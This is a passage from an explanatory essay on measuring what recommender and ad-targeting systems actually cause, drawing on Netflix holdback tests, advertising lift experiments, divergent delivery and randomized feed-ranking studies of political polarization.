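The gap is 130 − 10 = 120 plays. Selection accounts for 72 − 10 = 62 of them (about 52%), exposure for 18 − 10 = 8 (about 7%), and targeting for (130 − 72) − (18 − 10) = 50 (about 42%). These shares are close to the actual result for a typical recommended title on Netflix, which was 51.3% selection, 6.8% exposure and 41.9% targeting.

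Averaged over titles, exposure to a recommendation roughly triples an average user's probability of watching, but that probability is so small that tripling it adds few plays. Under matrix factorization, the three parts would be about equal, which suggests that most recent progress came from choosing the right users for each title. Targeting helps moderately popular titles the most. Nearly everyone already likes the biggest hits, and the most obscure titles may have too small an audience for the recommender to find.

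Zielnicki and colleagues add selection and targeting together and attribute 93% of the gap to the recommender's ability to identify the right users. This fairly describes how well the recommender predicts, but the recommender doesn't cause the selection part. In the example, the chosen users would have watched the title 72 times without a recommendation, so the recommendation caused only 58 of the 130 plays. A platform that took credit for all 130 would overstate its effect more than twofold.

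The size of the targeting share also depends on the model's assumption that a title's recommendation bonus is the same for every user. For a title that few people watch, the formula multiplies everyone's probability of playing it by about the same factor (1.8 in the example), so users who start with a higher probability gain more plays. The model therefore can't be used to determine whether Netflix finds people who are unusually responsive to recommendations or simply people who already like that sort of title. Zielnicki and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out individual differences in responsiveness.

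### Freezing the recommender for two months

Aridor and colleagues describe a holdback experiment, which didn't need a model of choice. Netflix ran it on 8,559,252 subscribers for 60 days, from February to April 2025. The control group kept the recommender as it was on the first day. The treatment group got the same recommender as most other customers, including every improvement that engineers released during the test.

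The improvements were routine. Engineers changed the ranker's architecture and training, added specialized rankers for parts of the interface, and updated the data that the models learn from. They also changed how much weight training gives to signals such as plays, viewing time and thumbs-up ratings. The experiment therefore measures the effect of two months of work by the whole outer loop, including changes to the proxy objective as well as better optimization of it.

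| Outcome | Increase over the frozen recommender |
|---|---|
| Days with at least one play | 0.21% |
| Viewing hours | 0.37% |
| Number of plays | 0.62% |
| Number of different titles played | 1.2% |

These small numbers don't show that the recommender has a small effect, because the control group still had a very good recommender that was at most two months out of date. Aridor and colleagues point out that the 0.21% is about a twentieth of the 4% that the structural model gives for returning to matrix factorization.

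The comparison is a little puzzling, though, because a gain of 0.21% every two months would compound to about 13% over a decade, three times the modelled difference. The two months may have been unusually productive, or the modelled 4% may be too low. The benefits of individual updates may also fade as later ones replace them, although Aridor and colleagues found that the effects were stable or growing over the 60 days of the experiment.

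Most of the change came from recommending fewer hits. Aridor and colleagues divided the titles into the most-played 5%, the next 45% and the least-played half. The improved recommender moved recommendations from the top group to the middle one and barely affected the bottom half. The concentration of recommendations fell by 5.7%, and the concentration of plays fell by 1.2%.

Their explanation is that a recommender falls back on popular titles when it has too little information about a user's other interests. Suppose someone would enjoy a little-known Danish crime series but sees only the current hit, dislikes the look of it, and closes the app. A better algorithm could find the crime series using the same data, and the person would watch it. The results fit this explanation, because people also started a larger share of their sessions from a recommendation.

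Two measures of whether people liked what they watched rose. People gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings and watched 1.3% more titles for at least half an hour (or to the end, if the title was shorter). As a share of titles played, however, both measures fell slightly. People may have cared less about the extra titles, since users generally give lower ratings and watch for less time as they play more titles. Aridor and colleagues tried to separate this effect from a change in the quality of the other choices, but couldn't determine whether the newly chosen titles were better or worse.

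More viewing also isn't the same as greater welfare. Netflix charges a subscription, so it values engagement largely as a sign that customers will stay. Zielnicki and colleagues think higher retention should reflect some benefit to customers, but they make no precise claims about welfare because their model doesn't identify why a recommendation works. A recommendation that helps someone find a film they love and one that keeps them up late into the night would both count as a day with a play.

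As in other A/B tests, both groups also choose from the same catalog, so the holdback would not measure the effect of any extra mid-sized series that Netflix commissions because the new recommender can find audiences for them. This probably matters little over sixty days, but over several years it could be a large part of a recommender's effect.

### Instagram's claim of a 50% fall

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, gave a much larger figure at a press briefing in Australia in September 2026. He said that engagement can fall by as much as 50% when people switch to a chronological feed, and that satisfaction scores also drop sharply (reported in Constantin, 2026, *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*).

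Neither Constantin's report nor other coverage of the briefing identifies a study or dataset behind the number. "As much as" could refer to the worst result among several tests, or to one group of users. "Engagement" could mean likes, minutes or days of use, and an app can lose half its likes without losing half its visitors. If the number compares people who chose a chronological feed with everyone else, it may exaggerate the feed's effect, because those people may already have wanted to use Instagram less. A randomized test would avoid this problem. Meta, which owns Instagram, has the means to run one, and in 2020 it worked with academics who randomly assigned Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds.

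Meta had an interest in the claim. Mosseri spoke while the Australian government was consulting on a law that would make platforms prompt users to turn ranking off. The briefing also launched "Algo Confessions", a series in which celebrities talk about how algorithms help them explore their interests (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram Chief warns against eliminating algorithms*). In late October, Mosseri was among the critics covered in *Australia’s proposed algorithmic opt-out gets pushback* (Hutchinson, 2026).

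However, the claim doesn't obviously serve Meta's interest. Mosseri presented the lost engagement as evidence that the average experience "gets much worse", and Schoon (2026), in *Instagram chief thinks a chronological feed is 'much worse'*, found it telling that his complaints included people spending less time on the platform. Constantin observes that the Australian bill's supporters regard time on the platform as the harm, so they hope for a large drop. If the figure is right, Mosseri has also admitted that the ranker can double some form of engagement compared with a plausible alternative.

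Mosseri's explanation was that brands and publishers fill a chronological feed and crowd out friends' posts. Constantin considers this the stronger part of the argument but replies that professional accounts post so much because the ranked feed rewarded them for it. A test that switches a few users to a chronological feed will therefore show them posts that creators made for the ranked one. If everybody switched, accounts might post more, because each new post would go straight to the top, or they might post less, because the ranker would no longer reward them. The short-term effect could therefore differ considerably from the long-term one.

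Instagram's 50% and Netflix's 16% measure different outcomes against different defaults, so the gap between them doesn't show that Instagram's recommender is three times as powerful. Only Netflix's figure comes with a method that readers can examine. Some Netflix subscribers also arrive already knowing which series to watch next, and an Instagram feed has no equivalent.

### From percentages to bits

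Now that there is a default, we can convert these effects to bits. Zielnicki and colleagues report only percentage changes in engagement, so we have to assume a starting point. Suppose half of all user-days (one user on one day) include a play. With random recommendations, that share would fall by 16%, from 50% to 42%.

Garrabrant's measure is the smallest disturbance of the default that does at least as well as the system. With only two outcomes, play or no play, the smallest disturbance that raises 42% to 50% is the actual change, and its size in bits is:

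0.42 × log₂(0.42 ÷ 0.50) + 0.58 × log₂(0.58 ÷ 0.50) = −0.10565 + 0.12419 ≈ 0.0185

By contrast, picking the best of 7,000 titles for the banner amounts to 12.8 bits of optimization when the default is a random title. The recommender selects very strongly, but people decide whether to watch television mostly for reasons other than what it recommends.

The same calculation gives the following results for the other effects. The first row assumes that Mosseri's figure refers to days of use, which may be wrong.

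| Fall in engagement under the default | Share of days with use: default → actual | Bits per user-day |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (Instagram, chronological feed) | 25% → 50% | 0.19 |
| 16% (Netflix, random titles) | 42% → 50% | 0.0185 |
| 12% (Netflix, popularity list) | 44% → 50% | 0.0104 |
| 4% (Netflix, matrix factorization) | 48% → 50% | 0.0012 |
| 0.21% (Netflix, frozen recommender) | 49.9% → 50% | 0.000003 |

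For small effects, the number of bits grows with the square of the effect, so the 16% effect, which is four times as large as the 4% effect, scores sixteen times as many bits. This makes the measure awkward for tracking progress, because about nineteen successive improvements of 0.21% would add up to the 4% effect, but their separate scores would total only about a twentieth of its score.

The result in bits also depends on the assumed starting point. A 16% fall would equal 0.12 bits per user-day if users had watched something on 90% of days instead of 50%, but only 0.002 if they had watched on 10% of days. Two platforms with the same percentage fall could therefore differ by a factor of more than fifty in bits.

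As with the near-identical videos, adding up the bits over a population gives a huge total. If 100 million people use the service and choose independently, 0.0185 bits each comes to about 1.9 million bits a day, though the fall is still only from 50% to 42%.

The total depends on what we count as an outcome. If the outcome is whether a user watches anything in a week, and the days are independent, the recommender raises the probability from 97.8% to 99.2%, which scores 0.013 bits. Scoring the seven days separately and adding them up gives 0.13 bits.

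We could also treat the whole population's day as a single outcome and use the total number of plays as the objective. Garrabrant's measure then gives at most 0.21 bits, however many users there are, because it is the smallest divergence from the default that achieves the same average, and gambles are allowed. One such gamble has a 13.8% chance that all 100 million people watch something and an 86.2% chance that everything stays as it would be with random recommendations. On average, half of the people watch something, just as they do with the real recommender. The gamble keeps at least 86.2% of the default probability of every outcome, so its divergence from the default is at most −log₂ 0.862, or 0.21 bits. We get the total of 1.9 million bits only if we score each person separately and add the scores.

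Users' choices probably aren't independent either, because people in the same household watch together, friends recommend shows to each other, and a popular new season brings millions back on the same evening. If the 100 million users were pairs who always made the same choice, there would be only 50 million separate decisions, and the total would be half as large. If everyone always did the same thing, the total would be only 0.0185 bits. A user's choices on consecutive days are also related, because someone in the middle of a series is likely to come back the next day.

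A standardized effect size avoids most of these problems. The recommender raises the share of days with a play by 8 percentage points. Under the default, the standard deviation of a single user-day is 49 points, so the effect is 0.16 standard deviations regardless of how many users the service has. It still depends on the starting point and the choice of outcome.

Bits are more useful for planning an experiment because they measure how quickly evidence accumulates. Suppose we know both rates exactly and want to tell whether a group of users has random recommendations or the real ones. Collecting 10 bits of evidence, or about 1,000 to 1, would take about 540 independent user-days on average. Detecting a frozen recommender from a 0.21% difference would take about 3.2 million user-days. A real experiment needs considerably more, because the same users return day after day and the rates have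 to be estimated. Netflix's holdback covered 514 million user-days, which few researchers outside a large platform could match.

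## Experiments on what optimized advertising causes

Netflix could detect a 0.21% effect because it ran the test on its own subscribers and logged everything they watched. Measuring an ad's effect is harder for an advertiser because the ad runs on someone else's platform and the targeting system selects people who are likely to buy.

### Finding buyers and creating them

Many advertisers ask the ad system for conversions, which are logged actions such as purchases or sign-ups. Like the click predictions in the pizzeria's auction, this objective doesn't account for whether people would have bought anyway. People who would have bought anyway are often easier to find than people an ad could persuade.

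Suppose a shoe shop runs two ads. A reminder goes to people who left shoes in their online basket, and an introduction goes to people who have never visited the shop. For each ad, a matching group of the same size doesn't see it.

| | Reminder | Introduction |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw the ad | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Purchases | 800 | 150 |
| Purchases in the matching group | 780 | 90 |
| Purchases the ad caused | 20 | 60 |
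| Lift | 2.6% | 67% |

Lift is the number of purchases an ad caused, as a percentage of the purchases that would have happened without it. A system that maximizes conversions will put the budget into the reminder ad because it has five times as many purchases as the introduction ad, even though the introduction ad causes three times as many.

### eBay switches off its search ads

*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports the best-known demonstration of this problem, a series of field experiments at eBay. In 2012, eBay stopped buying ads on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine for searches that included its name, but kept buying them on Google. About 99.5% of the lost clicks came back through the unpaid link to eBay, and the ads had no measurable short-term benefit.

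eBay then stopped its other Google search ads in a random selection of the 210 media markets in the United States. These ads did persuade new and infrequent customers to buy. But most of the money went on frequent customers, whose purchases didn't depend on the ads, and the average return was about −63%. In other words, eBay got back 37 cents of profit for each dollar it spent. Estimates that didn't use the experiment had put the return far higher.

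eBay was an extreme case, since people who type its name into a search engine are already on their way there. More recent evidence suggests that the problem is not confined to famous names or to search. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Attributed, But Not Incremental*, who all work for TikTok, studied the company's own advertising for new users. They define a cannibalization rate:

cannibalization rate = 1 − (conversions the ads caused ÷ conversions credited to the ads)

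If the shoe shop credits each ad with every purchase by someone who saw it, the rate is 97.5% for the reminder and 60% for the introduction. At TikTok, ads were consistently credited with more new users than experiments showed they had brought in.

TikTok can't run experiments on every channel every day, so its staff fitted a simple regression to the experiments they had and used it to estimate the rate for the remaining days. After the company adjusted its budgets using these estimates, the measured rate fell by about 15 percentage points. Because this is a before-and-after comparison, other changes may explain some of the fall. The rate can also be negative, for instance if people who see an ad tell their friends about the app, so ads can cause more conversions than they are credited with.

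### How many people a trial needs

Lewis and Rao (2013) showed in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* why even experiments often fail to remedy misleading attribution. They analysed 25 online experiments with large American retailers and financial firms, which had spent $2.8 million on the ads.

Their representative retail campaign costs 14 cents per person, and the retailer keeps half of each sale as gross profit. To earn a return of 25%, the campaign has to raise sales by 35 cents per person. Average sales over the two weeks are $7 per person, but most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot, so the standard deviation is $75. With *N* people in each of two equal groups, the expected *t*-statistic (the effect divided by its standard error) is:

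*t* = √(*N*/2) × 0.35/75

A trial with two million people, split evenly, gives a *t* of 3.3, enough to show that the ads had an effect. With 200,000 people, *t* is 1.04, and the trial would fail to detect the effect of this healthy campaign 74% of the time.

Measuring a campaign's return is harder than showing that the ads had any effect. A campaign that breaks even raises sales by 28 cents, 7 cents less than the one that returns 25%. Telling those two apart takes 50 million people, 25 times as many as showing with the same confidence that the ads had an effect. In the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), the median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide.

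The same arithmetic is also a problem for studies without random assignment. The profitable campaign explains about one part in 185,000 of the variation in sales, so a tiny unnoticed difference between people who saw the ad and people who didn't will swamp its effect. Lewis and Rao give the example of an ad that costs half a cent to show and earns $30 per extra sale, so it breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000. They calculate that if viewers were already 10% more likely to buy, this difference would be 600 times the ad's effect. That holds only if 10% means ten percentage points, which would be a large difference for most products. If the ad system raised the purchase rate among viewers from 5% to 5.5%, the difference would be 30 times the ad's effect, still far too large for anyone to estimate that effect from sales records.

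Trials have since become much larger. Advertisers can now run them on Facebook at no extra cost. The median trial in a sample of 663 from 2019 and 2020 had 7.4 million users and lasted 30 days, or about 32 million person-weeks. But the sample included only trials with at least a million people in the group eligible for ads, and the researchers counted whether people bought, which is less noisy than how much they spent. Large advertisers can now measure how many conversions their ads cause, but small ones often can't, and the return in dollars is harder to measure for both.

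### Whether good data can replace an experiment

The Facebook trials were part of a project to measure how wrong cheaper methods of estimating advertising's effects are. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) started with 15 campaigns from 2015, each with between 2 million and 140 million users.

In a lift test, Facebook randomly divides the advertiser's target audience into a test group and a control group. The auction runs as usual for both. If the advertiser's ad wins for someone in the control group, Facebook removes it and shows the runner-up. The control group therefore sees what it would have seen without the campaign. Some people in the test group never see the ad, because they don't open the app or other ads win. To get the effect on those who do see it, analysts divide the difference in outcomes between the groups by the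 share of the test group who saw it.

Gordon and colleagues then ignored the control group and compared people in the test group who saw the ad with those who didn't, adjusting for demographics and past behaviour. In half of the campaigns, every method they tried was off by a factor of three, usually overestimating the effect. People who are active online see more ads and buy more online. The ad system also favours likely buyers, and competing bids determine which of them see the ad.

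Better statistics and more data did not solve the problem. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) repeated the comparison on the 663 trials with over 5,000 facts about each user, including Facebook's own predictions of who would convert. It used an older method, which matches people with similar chances of seeing the ad, and a newer one, double machine learning, which also models who would have converted anyway.

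| Median lift | Randomized trial | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a product | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The final version, published in 2023, has slightly different medians but the same conclusion. A lift of 5% means that of every 21 people who saw the ad and bought, one bought because of the ad. The effect also shrinks from the early steps to the late ones, so a campaign may look much weaker when judged by sales than by page views.

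Gordon and colleagues attribute the problem to the data rather than the methods. An analyst would need to know what happened in every auction to correct for the selection, and platforms don't usually keep those records. One of the three researchers worked at Meta, Facebook's owner, which had little reason to want its customers to learn that common methods exaggerate the effects of ads.

### Divergent delivery

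Platforms also offer A/B tests to help advertisers learn which of two ads is better. The test randomly decides which ad each user is eligible to see. The ad system then chooses which eligible users actually see it, and targets a different audience for each ad. This is called divergent delivery.

Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, imagine a landscaper who tests an ad about attractive gardens against one about saving water. Here is their case with invented click rates:

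| | Nature lovers | Craft fans | Who sees the ad | Overall click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive gardens | 6% | 2% | 20% nature lovers, 80% craft fans | 2.8% |
| Saving water | 5% | 1% | 80% nature lovers, 20% craft fans | 4.2% |

The ad about attractive gardens does better with both kinds of people, but the other ad wins the test because the system shows it to people who click more on either ad. The landscaper might then repaint the vans with a slogan about water and lose customers.

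Braun and Schwartz ran into the problem while helping the City of Detroit recruit staff. They tested 14 ads on Facebook and Instagram and specified the same audience for all of them. Women made up 52.2% of the people who saw ads for a domestic violence officer and 47.4% of those who saw ads for a patrol officer. Gender was one of the few characteristics the researchers could check. Each ad had its own control group, but the lifts still weren't comparable between ads because each applied only to the people the system had chosen for that ad.

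*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) compared the audiences in 181,890 A/B tests on 86 characteristics, most of them taken from the numerical profile Meta uses to rank ads. In 22% of the comparisons, the audiences differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation. In 3,204 lift tests, the test and control groups differed that much in only 0.16% of comparisons, which supports the randomized figures that Gordon and colleagues relied on.

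Four of the five researchers worked for Meta, and they describe divergent delivery as intentional. An advertiser who plans to use the same system after the test may only want to know which combination of ad and audience gets more conversions. But the test can't show which ad causes more conversions, because it has no group that sees no ads. Burtch and colleagues found no imbalance when every version had identical settings for budget, bidding, targeting and placement. Only three of the 181,890 tests met their strictest criteria, and a search over two years found 17 more, so this method is promising but unproven. Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025) complain in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests* that academics have often overlooked the problem too.

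Netflix's holdback doesn't have this flaw, because it counted everyone in both groups, including people who watched nothing.

### Ads written by AI

Language models now write many ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a test of AdLlama, a model that Meta trained on the past performance of ads. A system like this can produce new candidates for the auction instead of only choosing among those that advertisers supply.

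In *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), people preferred AI-written ads to human ones 59.1% of the time, but preferring an ad doesn't show that someone would buy the product. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) took 1,152 ads that people had made with AI, ran them on X, and measured clicks and viewing time. But X's bidding algorithm could find a different audience for each ad, so differences in the results may not be due to the ads alone.

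*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports sales figures from randomized trials at a large online retailer in 2023 and 2024. One of the researchers worked for the retailer and two were consultants to it. In one trial, AI rewrote the titles of Google ads for half of 1.2 million products. Views fell by 7.7% and clicks by 10.3%, with no significant change in sales. The model had no special training for advertising, and current models might do better.

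That result doesn't show that the lost clicks were worthless. The averages and standard deviations that Fang and colleagues report imply a standard error for sales of about 4% of average sales, so the trial could easily have missed a 5% fall. The retailer also tried AI-written phone notifications on 13.7 million customers. Orders rose, but the 1.6% gain in sales was not significant because the standard error was nearly 3%. Both trials still had the measurement problem that Lewis and Rao described.

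The largest gain in these trials, 16.3% in sales, came from a chatbot that answered customers' questions before they bought. Its control group got an automatic message saying that no customer service was available. Most of the other trials compared AI with work that people had already done reasonably well.

### What clicks and revenue measure

If the default is no ad, an ad causes every click it gets, so an advertising system can have considerable optimization power over clicks. But many purchases would happen without the ad, so an estimate of the system's optimization power over purchases can be wrong by a huge factor if it starts from the purchases credited to ads.

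The shoe shop's reminder raised the purchase rate from 7.8% to 8%. It scores 0.00004 bits per person by Garrabrant's measure, which is the smallest disturbance of the default that does as well. If an analyst instead takes the general public as the default, and 1% of the public buys shoes there, the same ad scores 0.075 bits, nearly 2,000 times as many. The introduction had less than a fifth of the reminder's purchases, but it scores 0.002 bits against its proper default, about 50 times the reminder's true score.

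Revenue is no better as a measure of influence over buyers, because advertisers can pay for years without learning whether their ads work. Lewis and Rao found that otherwise similar firms in the same industry spent vastly different amounts on advertising, as we would expect if few of them knew their returns. A system can therefore succeed at raising the platform's revenue without causing people to buy more of the advertised products.

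Even a perfect lift test measures the effect of one campaign rather than of the ad system. The control group still sees other advertisers' ads, which the same system chose. We also cannot add up the lifts of all campaigns to get the system's total effect, because one shoe shop's extra sale may have been taken from another shop. Measuring the total effect on purchases would require a group that sees no ads.

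To isolate the effect of targeting, a platform would have to show the same ads to randomly chosen members of the audience and compare the lift with that from targeted ads. Outsiders can't do this, because only the platform can switch its targeting off. Targeting might increase the conversions that the shop sees in its reports but reduce the number that the ad causes. For example, the reminder might cause 20 purchases per 10,000 people when the system picks the audience, but 30 with a random audience.

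## Experiments on effects outside the objective

A feed can also change things outside its objective, such as how angry people are, whom they follow and what they think about politics. These effects are harder to measure than clicks because platforms don't log opinions, so researchers have to ask people and then work out whether the ranking made a difference.

### The 2020 election experiments

The best-known experiment ran on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election campaign. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to move a random group of consenting users from the ranked feed to a chronological one, with the newest posts first. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active, so the ranking raised engagement.

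Guess and colleagues found that chronological feeds showed people more political content and more untrustworthy content on both Facebook and Instagram, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Yet over three months they detected no change in political attitudes or in affective polarization, which is hostility toward the other party.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that the study hadn't accounted for temporary emergency changes Facebook made to its feed algorithm after the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. According to their analysis, these changes reduced misinformation in the ranked feed, which was the control condition. The chronological feed may therefore have looked worse partly because the ranked feed contained less misinformation than usual, and readers could wrongly conclude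 that the everyday algorithm keeps misinformation down.

The objection concerns what people saw more than what they believed, so it doesn't overturn the null result on attitudes. But it means that for part of the three months, the trial compared a chronological feed with an emergency algorithm. The episode also suggests that Facebook could considerably affect misinformation, since it could reduce the amount in people's feeds within weeks when it chose to.

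### What the ranking selects

Twitter let users switch between a ranked timeline and a chronological one, which made the two easy to compare. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected both timelines at the same moment for each of 806 American users (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). They took the first ten tweets from the ranked timeline and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. Each user then rated all the tweets in random order.

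| Rating | Ranked compared with chronological, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
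| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium. In the last row, users said they would rather not see the political tweets that the ranked timeline picked, even though Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that people spend more time on that timeline. This suggests that engagement was a poor proxy for what users wanted, at least in politics.

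Ranking tweets by what users say they want also has side effects. Milli and colleagues built a third timeline from the ten tweets each person had rated highest. It contained less anger and hostility, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side. Attacks on that side were about as common as before. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side.

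*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an earlier experiment that gave a chronological feed to a random group of about two million Twitter users. Twitter's ranking algorithm favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones, but there was no evidence that it favoured extreme groups.

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports similar results for X (formerly Twitter), using accounts run by AI agents. For left-leaning accounts, X's ranked "For You" feed contained over 22% more right-leaning content and 80% more toxic content than the chronological "Following" feed. For right-leaning accounts, it contained 17% less left-leaning content, with no significant change in toxic content. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, a common criticism of such audits is that a ranker learns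 from its users' preferences, so an auditor who doesn't account for real users' behaviour can't tell what the algorithm itself adds.

### Angry replies

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, August 2026) suggests one way this could happen. The researchers collected both feeds from 715 American users in September and October 2024. A language model labelled the posts with the values they expressed, from a standard list of 19 that includes tradition, caring and personal security. The participants also reported their own values. The researchers then calculated rank correlations, which are +1 if two orderings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

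Participants' values correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts from the accounts they followed, so people tended to follow accounts they agreed with. But among those posts, the algorithm tended to promote the ones that clashed with the user's values, with a correlation of −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a replication, the correlation was −0.20 for Democrats and very slightly positive for Republicans.

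Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. People usually like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to posts that infuriate them. X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A Democrat who argues with a conservative post may therefore see more posts like it and argue with those too.

The evidence for this loop is thin. The study was observational, and the data on participants' own engagement cover only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Epstein and colleagues report an average share of 6.8% for replies, which would mean only about 65 replies if it applied to the total. They say the mechanism needs a causal test.

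X may have run something close to such an experiment. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said in response to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) that the reply predictor had been the largest source of ragebait. He said that in July 2026 X multiplied the predictor's influence by 15 for posts by friends, and ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. He gave no data, but if he is right, a large side effect depended on how the scoring formula treated a single kind of action.

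### Reranking hostile posts

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reranked participants' For You feeds to test whether feeds change people, which comparing feeds can't show. Their browser extension intercepted each feed and sent it to a server, and the reordered feed appeared about three seconds later. On the server, a language model checked the political posts for eight signs of hostility, such as support for political violence or opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile, and they made up about 11% of what participants saw.

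In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American partisans completed the study, which had a three-day baseline followed by seven days of reranking. In one trial, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for half the participants. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that fitted the user's own politics.

The day after the study ended, participants rated their feelings toward the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who had seen less hostility were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). These intervals are wide, so the true effects could be much smaller or larger. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarization. Short surveys inside the feed showed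 effects in the same direction, with stronger statistical evidence, as well as changes in anger of about 5 points out of 100 that had faded by the final survey.

The first trial cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%, or roughly 15 posts a day on average, while the second raised it by only 23%, or roughly 4 posts a day. The effects were about the same size. Adding hostile posts might therefore have a larger effect per post than removing them, but the confidence intervals are too wide to tell.

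Because the researchers chose the ranking, these results give a lower bound on X's performative power over people's feelings about their opponents, at least for people like the participants. They don't show that X's own algorithm makes anyone more hostile.

The change would have reduced engagement on X only slightly, if at all. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on likes, reposts or time on the platform, while The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes. An engagement ranker could still promote hostile posts for such a small gain.

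### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested X's actual ranking. In the summer of 2023 they paid active American users to keep a randomly assigned feed, either ranked or chronological, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 3,759 had been using the ranked feed before the study and 1,206 the chronological one. The experiment therefore measured the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

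| Effect, in standard deviations | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| All political attitudes above, combined | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
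| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Among people who had been on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the ranked one called the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who didn't switch. The shift in opinions seems to have come from Republicans and independents, since Democrats' views barely changed.

For these users, the ranking changed political attitudes nearly as much as it changed engagement. The two effects are also similar by Garrabrant's measure. The share who used X at least as much as before the study rose from 76.8% to 82.1%, which is 0.013 bits per person. The change in opinion about the Trump investigations is also 0.013 bits. Both estimates are uncertain, and the engagement figures come from a survey, but a system built to raise one quantity can evidently change another by a similar amount.

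If switching the algorithm off reversed the effect of switching it on, the combined attitudes should have fallen by about 0.12 standard deviations. They didn't fall at all, and the gap between the two results is nearly three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain the difference. The ranked feed showed users posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. By the end of the study, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who hadn't. Someone who then turned the algorithm off would keep seeing posts from those accounts.

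The two groups may also differ in ways that nobody measured. People who choose a chronological feed might react differently to a ranked one than other people do. Reweighting the groups to match on age, education and similar characteristics didn't remove the asymmetry, but personality could still explain part of it.

The trial does not establish whether the conservative shift is a side effect of optimizing engagement. The ranking favoured posts with far more likes and comments, as an engagement ranker would, but the trial tested everything X's algorithm did, including any adjustments the company made for other reasons. Gauthier and colleagues note that the results depend on the platform owner's preferences. The earlier experiment on two million users is some evidence against a purely deliberate tilt, because Twitter's ranking already favoured the right before Elon Musk bought the company.

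### Why the results differ

Four of these studies asked about feelings toward political opponents, and their answers look contradictory.

| Study | Change to the feed | When people answered | Effect on feelings toward opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological instead of ranked | Up to three months after the start | None detected |
| Milli and colleagues | Ranked tweets compared with chronological ones | Right after reading each tweet | 0.17 standard deviations worse |
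| Piccardi and colleagues | Less or more hostile content | A day after the week of reranking | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 degrees colder |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking switched on or off | After about seven weeks | None detected (measured together with partisanship) |

Timing explains part of the difference. A nasty tweet can make someone think worse of the other party for a minute without changing what they say in a survey weeks later. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the reactions they measured may not last.

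The size and direction of the change in content also matter. A chronological feed changes several kinds of content at once. On Facebook it showed people more political and untrustworthy posts but fewer uncivil ones, and these changes could have opposite effects on how people feel. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the kind of content they suspected of affecting people's feelings, and removed nearly all of it.

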